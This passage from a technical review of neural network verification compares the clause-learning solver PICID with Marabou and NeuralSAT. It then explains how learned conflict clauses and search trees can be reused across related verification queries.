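| | PICID, 16 cores | 63 | 200 | 396 | 52 |

On one core, PICID returned 568 UNSAT answers and Marabou 462. One of PICID's answers, on CERSYVE, was wrong. PICID was 2.5 to 6 times as fast as Marabou on UNSAT queries, depending on the benchmark, and 0.56 to 4.2 times as fast on SAT queries.

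The latest revision of the paper reports the same pattern but slightly smaller gains, with ratios of 2.3 to 5 for UNSAT and 0.66 to 2.9 for SAT.

The contrast between UNSAT and SAT queries is clearest on MNIST_FC. In the latest revision, PICID solved more UNSAT queries than Marabou (209 against 165) but fewer SAT queries (25 against 36). This fits the expectation that learned clauses help most when the solver has to close the whole tree. The pattern doesn't hold on SAFENLP, where PICID solved 50 more SAT queries than Marabou, although it was slightly slower on those that every configuration solved.

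### What 16 cores add

With 16 cores, PICID solved 46 more SAT queries and 18 more UNSAT ones than with a single core. Most of the additional SAT answers came from MNIST_FC, where the number rose from 30 to 63. Several workers search different parts of the tree at the same time, so one can find a counterexample while another is still searching a part that has none.

On UNSAT queries, running PICID on 16 cores instead of one reduced the average time by a factor of only 1.1 to 2.1. These averages exclude the queries that only the parallel version solved, so they understate its advantage on hard queries. On MNIST_FC, however, the parallel version solved 12 fewer UNSAT queries than the single-core version.

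One likely reason is that each worker has its own SAT solver and can't use the clauses the others have learned. Split-and-Conquer also fixes a few phases before a worker starts, whether or not those ReLUs are good ones to split on. Isac and colleagues plan to let workers share clauses together with their proofs.

The separate searches also make the final proof slower to check. On ACAS Xu, the average checking time rose from 173 seconds with one core to 329 seconds with 16, and it increased on the other three benchmarks too. Isac and colleagues suspect that the workers' proofs repeat some of the same steps.

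### How strong is the baseline?

The version of Marabou in this comparison must justify every bound it uses to close a branch. In an early test on ACAS Xu, recording these justifications increased Marabou's running time by only 5.7% on average. The greater disadvantage is that the solver can't use a technique until someone has worked out how to prove its conclusions. Isac and colleagues plan to extend proof production to more methods so that PICID can use a wider range of optimisations.

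The PICID paper describes its baseline only as the standard proof-producing variant of Marabou and doesn't specify whether it runs DeepSoI, the default local search in Marabou 2.0. DeepSoI is most useful on SAT queries, so if the baseline ran without it, PICID's additional SAT answers on SAFENLP would show only an improvement over a weakened Marabou. Both solvers would also have to use a branching rule other than pseudo-impact, whose scores come from DeepSoI's flips.

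Older results suggest that the baseline is weak. In 2020, Wu and colleagues ran sequential Marabou on 180 ACAS Xu queries and solved 141 within an hour. The proof-producing version solved 124 of 180 within 90 minutes, and PICID solved 139. The two sets are probably the same, because each has 180 queries from a benchmark with 45 networks. If so, PICID with clause learning solved about as many queries as a version of Marabou that was several years older and had a shorter time limit. The comparison is rough because the hardware and solver settings differed, but it makes it hard to argue that PICID would beat the default search in Marabou 2.0.

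The comparison also can't isolate the effect of clause learning, because PICID differs from the baseline in several ways at once. CaDiCaL controls the search, VSIDS influences the splits, and the solver can jump back over several levels and reuse learned clauses. None of the three configurations in the tool paper has PICID's other components without clause learning. A better control would be PICID with clauses that list the whole failed path. This would keep the same two solvers and show how much the proof analysis helps by shortening clauses.

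Checking times provide some indirect evidence that the search improved. On average, an independent checker verified PICID's single-core proofs 3.3 to 4.6 times as fast as Marabou's. Checking time doesn't depend on how fast the verifier ran, so PICID's proofs must have been easier to check. Smaller search trees would explain this, but so would the removal of unnecessary lemmas, which shortens a proof even if the search explores just as many branches.

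It is unclear whether the developers have merged PICID's code into Marabou's main release. The README in a copy of the Marabou repository lists the DeepSoI search as the default.

### Marabou and NeuralSAT on activation patterns

Another experiment in the 2025 version of the paper is less favourable to clause learning on UNSAT queries. It uses neural activation patterns (NAPs), which restrict a query to inputs that put certain ReLUs in given phases. Isac and colleagues compared an early version of their solver with Marabou and NeuralSAT. The table gives the number of queries each tool solved and, in brackets, its average time on those queries.

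| Scenario | Result | Early PICID | Marabou | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SAT | 37 (2,006 s) | 47 (1,918 s) | 188 (3.6 s) |
| 2 | SAT | 396 (1,150 s) | 239 (240 s) | 506 (3.1 s) |
| 3a | SAT | 612 (1,044 s) | 408 (253 s) | 156 (6.1 s) |
| 3b | UNSAT | 1,020 (430 s) | 1,020 (10 s) | 1,018 (766 s) |

Marabou and early PICID solved the same number of UNSAT queries, but Marabou was 43 times as fast. Clause learning may well take more time than it saves on queries this short. Marabou may also have been able to use faster methods here than in the later comparison, where it had to produce proofs.

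By contrast, early PICID solved more SAT queries than Marabou across the three scenarios (1,045 versus 694), although Marabou did better in scenario 1. The average times are harder to compare because each covers a different set of queries. Early PICID's averages are longer in scenarios 2 and 3a, possibly because they include hard queries that Marabou never finished.

NeuralSAT solved 850 of the SAT queries, all with an adversarial attack that it ran before the main search. With the attack switched off, it timed out on every one, so its short times are not evidence about its clause learning. The attack did very well in scenarios 1 and 2 and much worse in 3a, where early PICID solved almost four times as many queries. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of early PICID's clauses, because none of the columns shows early PICID without learning.

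On the benchmarks in the latest revision, NeuralSAT solves more queries than PICID. Isac and colleagues had expected this, because NeuralSAT's proofs contain much less detail. A checker has to solve a series of mixed-integer programs to confirm them, whereas it can verify PICID's proofs by following individual logical and arithmetic steps. PICID is therefore a reasonable choice when the user needs a detailed proof, but NeuralSAT is stronger when only the answer matters. In the tool-paper version, technical problems prevented Isac and colleagues from generating and checking NeuralSAT's proofs.

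### One wrong answer

PICID gave at least one wrong answer in these experiments, returning UNSAT on a CERSYVE query for which Marabou found a counterexample. Isac and colleagues attribute the problems on this benchmark to numerical instability. Marabou calculates with floating-point numbers, so a rounding error can make a possible search state look impossible.

If PICID derived a conflict clause from such an error, the clause could also have excluded counterexamples elsewhere in the tree. The paper does not report whether this happened in the CERSYVE query.

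Before PICID writes a proof vector, it checks that the weighted sum is negative. If the check fails, PICID leaves that step unproved and marks it as a hole. The proof of the wrong answer had such holes, which marked the parts of the search where the error could have occurred. A user should therefore treat an UNSAT answer with holes as unproven until a more precise solver has examined those parts.

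As a second safeguard, a separate program called Carcara checks the completed proofs with exact arithmetic. In the single-core experiments, it found 510 of PICID's proofs fully valid, three valid except for holes, and one invalid. That is 99.2% fully valid, slightly below the figure of over 99.9% that Isac and colleagues give in the text. These counts exclude 54 other UNSAT answers. PICID settled some during preprocessing, before it starts writing a proof, and Carcara ran out of time or memory on others.

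## Reusing conflict clauses across related queries

Verifiers normally discard their learned clauses after each query, even though the next query is often very similar. For example, to find the largest change to an image that a classifier withstands, a user runs a binary search over the size of the change, calling the verifier at each step. Narrowing the answer from between 0 and 0.5 to within 0.001 takes nine queries on the same network and image. Tools that explain a classifier's decision also run long series of queries to find which pixels the decision depends on. If each query starts from scratch, the verifier may rule out the same branches repeatedly. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) keep the clauses and reuse them in later queries for which they are still valid.

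### When a clause remains valid

If every solution of a new query also solves the old one, any combination of phases that is impossible in the old query is also impossible in the new one, so a clause that excludes it still holds. Elsaleh and colleagues call the new query a refinement of the old one if it meets three conditions, which together guarantee this. Both queries must concern the same network, so that an input produces the same phases in each. The new input region must lie inside the old one, and the new set of unacceptable outputs must lie inside the old set.

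In the two-ReLU network from the opening section, a₁ = ReLU(x), a₂ = ReLU(−x) and the condition is a₁ + a₂ ≥ 0.8. Suppose x lies between −0.55 and 1.05. If ReLU 1 is inactive, x is at most zero and the sum is at most 0.55, which is too small to meet the condition. The solver can therefore learn the clause "ReLU 1 is active". This clause still holds if the range of x shrinks or the required sum rises to 0.9.

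If the range grows to include x = −0.8, that point is a counterexample with ReLU 1 inactive, and the old clause would wrongly exclude it. Lowering the required sum to 0.5 has the same effect, because x = −0.5 then becomes a counterexample. The clause still holds even in a larger region as long as x stays above −0.8, but the solver would have to prove it again to establish this.

Some closely related queries can't share clauses in either direction. One query might test whether a small change to an image of a 3 can make the network classify it as an 8, and another whether such a change can make the network classify it as a 5. Neither set of unacceptable outputs contains the other, so neither query refines the other.

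### A binary search over the radius

Suppose the reference input is x = 0.25, and a user wants to know how far x can move before a₁ + a₂ reaches 0.8. The answer is 0.55, since the nearest counterexample is x = 0.8. The search starts with a radius between 0 and 1.6 and stops when the interval is 0.1 wide. The solver explores the inactive phase first and tightens bounds only from the input side. (Working back from the output condition would make the split in this example unnecessary.)

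| Step | Radius | Range of x | Inherited clauses | Result | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.55 to 1.05 | none | SAT | 0 to 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.15 to 0.65 | from radius 0.8 | UNSAT | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.35 to 0.85 | from radius 0.8, not 0.4 | SAT | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.25 to 0.75 | from radii 0.8 and 0.6, not 0.4 | UNSAT | 0.5 to 0.6 |

In step 1, the relaxation has false solutions, such as x = 0.5, so the solver splits on ReLU 1. The inactive branch fails, so the solver stores the clause "ReLU 1 is active" and then finds a counterexample in the active branch.

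In step 2 the relaxation has no solution, so the search ends without a split. This result is equivalent to a clause that excludes every activation pattern. The clause is correct at radius 0.4, but the solver would wrongly return UNSAT at radius 0.6 if it reused the clause in step 3.

Step 3 does inherit the clause from radius 0.8. The relaxation again has false solutions, such as x = 0.75, but this time the solver can fix ReLU 1 as active without splitting. ReLU 2 must then be inactive, and the LP solver returns a real counterexample between 0.8 and 0.85. In step 4 the relaxation has no solution, and the search ends.

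Clauses from an UNSAT query are never useful later in such a search, because every later radius is larger. A refinement of an UNSAT query is also UNSAT, so there is no reason to pose it. All reusable clauses come from branches that failed before the solver found a counterexample or ran out of time. If the solver had explored the active phase first in step 1, it would have found the counterexample at once and would have had no clause to reuse.

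Elsaleh and colleagues' search differs from this one in two ways. First, after a SAT answer, it lowers the upper limit to the counterexample's distance, which may be well below the radius it tested. In step 1, a counterexample at x = 0.9 would have reduced the limit to 0.65. Second, if the query at the middle of the interval times out, the search tries a radius a quarter of the way up, where it can reuse the unfinished query's clauses. If that query also times out, the search tries three quarters of the way up, where it can't use the clauses from either unfinished query.

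### Storing and checking the clauses

Elsaleh and colleagues built their method on Marabou, which directs the search and calls the SAT solver CaDiCaL only to check the clauses. PICID combines the same two programs but uses CaDiCaL to direct the search.

A pool stores the clauses from each query under that query's number. Each new query comes with a list of the earlier queries it refines, and the solver loads their clauses into a fresh copy of CaDiCaL. The search then handles each state as follows:

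1. Marabou tightens the bounds. If it finds a counterexample, it returns SAT.
2. If the bounds rule out a solution, Marabou stores the splits on the path as a new clause and closes the branch. It doesn't store the clause if the query's pool already has one that uses only some of the same splits.
3. Otherwise, CaDiCaL takes the phases fixed so far, whether by splits or by bounds, and checks whether the remaining ReLUs can satisfy all the clauses.
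4. If they can't, Marabou closes the branch. If the clauses force further phases, Marabou fixes those ReLUs and adds the resulting constraints.
5. If the branch is still open, Marabou splits on another ReLU.

Conflict clauses that include every decision on the path to a conflict can't prune the search tree that produced them. They can still be useful in the next query, which builds a new tree, because the SAT solver CaDiCaL can combine many of these long clauses there.

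Suppose an earlier query made ReLU 1 inactive and then closed all four combinations of phases for ReLUs 2 and 3. Each combination gave one clause over the three ReLUs. When the new query makes ReLU 1 inactive, CaDiCaL finds that no phases for ReLUs 2 and 3 satisfy all four clauses, so Marabou can close the branch without splitting on either. In the same way, one check could save Marabou from repeating the search of a closed subtree that contains thousands of states.

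Reusing conflict clauses works best when the new query splits on mostly the same ReLUs as the old one. Shorter clauses, such as those PICID derives from proofs, would apply more often, but Elsaleh and colleagues leave them to future work.

The method calls CaDiCaL at every search state that the bounds don't resolve, and it also takes time to store and load the clauses. The paper doesn't measure this overhead separately. It was probably small in the experiments, where the solver stored about a hundred or fewer clauses per task.

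### Three tasks

Elsaleh and colleagues compared Marabou with and without clause reuse on three tasks. The table gives averages per task. "Uses" counts how often the inherited clauses closed a branch or fixed a ReLU.

| Task | Number tested | Solved without / with reuse | Time without / with reuse | Clauses stored | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius, MNIST | 1,000 | 160 / 185 | 315.6 s / 233.5 s | 107.4 | 8.2 |
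| Input splitting, spacecraft docking | 491 | 489 / 491 | 84.1 s / 43.9 s | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Explanations, traffic signs | 70 | – | – | 92.1 | 2.3 |

The radius task used a fully connected MNIST network from the verification competition, with two layers of 256 ReLUs, and searched to a precision of 0.001. Clause reuse made the task 1.35 times as fast and allowed 25 more inputs to be solved, but more than 800 of the 1,000 inputs still timed out. The paper doesn't specify whether the average times include the timeouts.

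The second task comes from training a network that certifies a spacecraft's docking controller. The network represents a Lyapunov function, which can prove that the spacecraft reaches its target and avoids unsafe states. A program trains the network, verifies it, adds any counterexamples to the training data and trains it again. This produced 680 queries. If Marabou didn't solve a query within 5 seconds, it halved the widest input range and tried each half with a time limit 1.5 times as long, up to 20 minutes in total.

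Each part inherits clauses from all the larger regions that contain it, but not from the other half. Reuse made this task 1.92 times as fast, the largest gain of the three. The comparison leaves out 189 queries that needed no input splitting and so had no clauses to inherit. Including them would lower the speedup only to about 1.88, even if each took the full 5 seconds, assuming the published averages cover all 491 queries.

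The third task looks for a small set of pixels that determines how a convolutional network classifies a traffic sign, whatever values the other pixels take. The program frees a group of pixels and runs the verifier. If the result is SAT or a timeout, the program tries a smaller group, and the query on this smaller region can reuse the clauses from the previous one. If the result is UNSAT, those pixels stay free and the program goes on to free others, so the clauses from that query are of no use.

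Clause reuse brought little benefit here. Of 1,000 images, 930 produced no reusable clauses, and Elsaleh and colleagues left them out. On the other 70, reuse reduced the average explanation from 848.5 features to 844.2, about 0.5%. For roughly the first 20 seconds, the version without reuse was sometimes slightly ahead, which they attribute to the time spent recording clauses. After that, the version with reuse tended to find smaller explanations sooner.

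The speedups on the first two tasks are large for so few uses. Reuse saved about 10 seconds per use on the radius task and 24 seconds per use on the docking task. Savings this large are possible because one use can spare the solver from searching a large subtree, and closing a branch in time can prevent a timeout and all the input splits that would follow. But Elsaleh and colleagues also changed Marabou to keep the encoded network between queries instead of rebuilding it, and it isn't clear from the paper whether the baseline had this change too. Running the new version with an empty clause pool would have shown how much of the speedup came from the clauses.

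### When the network itself changes

Developers often change a network slightly after verifying it, for example by rounding its weights to save memory. Clauses learned from the original network may then be false even if the input region and the output condition stay the same. In the two-ReLU network with x between −0.55 and 1.05, suppose the input of ReLU 2 changes from −x to −1.5x. Then x = −0.55 gives a₂ = 0.825, which is a counterexample with ReLU 1 inactive, so the clause "ReLU 1 is active" no longer holds. A much smaller change would leave the clause valid, but the solver would have to check that it did.

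Earlier incremental verifiers reuse the search tree instead. The leaves of a tree together cover every activation pattern, whatever the weights are, so the solver can start from the old leaves and check each one on the new network. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes an example tree with nine states, five of them leaves. Starting from the leaves takes five bound calculations instead of nine if no leaf needs another split.

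Their verifier, IVAN, also measures how much each split improved the bounds on the old network. It removes the splits that helped least and favours the best ones when it has to split again. On MNIST and CIFAR10 networks with rounded weights, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast on average as starting from scratch. The benefit depends on how similar the networks are. When Ugare and colleagues randomly changed every weight by 2%, IVAN was still faster on all five networks they tested, but at 10% it was slower on four of them.

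Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023) take a similar approach in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, which presents DeepInc, a solver built on Marabou. They considered clause reuse unsuitable because changing the weights can alter every constraint slightly. If the old query was SAT, DeepInc first searches the branch that contained the counterexample. If it was UNSAT, DeepInc checks whether each leaf of the old search tree is still UNSAT. On five ACAS Xu networks with weight changes of up to 5%, DeepInc was faster than Marabou in 81% of cases and took about half as long in total. On the SAT queries where it was slower, the new counterexample was always in a different branch from the old one.

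Reusing the tree can also help when the network is unchanged but the input region grows, which is when clauses may fail. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) compute explanations by allowing more and more input features to vary. Each successful proof lets one more feature vary in the next query, which enlarges its region. Their algorithm starts the next search from the leaves of an earlier tree, which is safe because the verifier rechecks every leaf.
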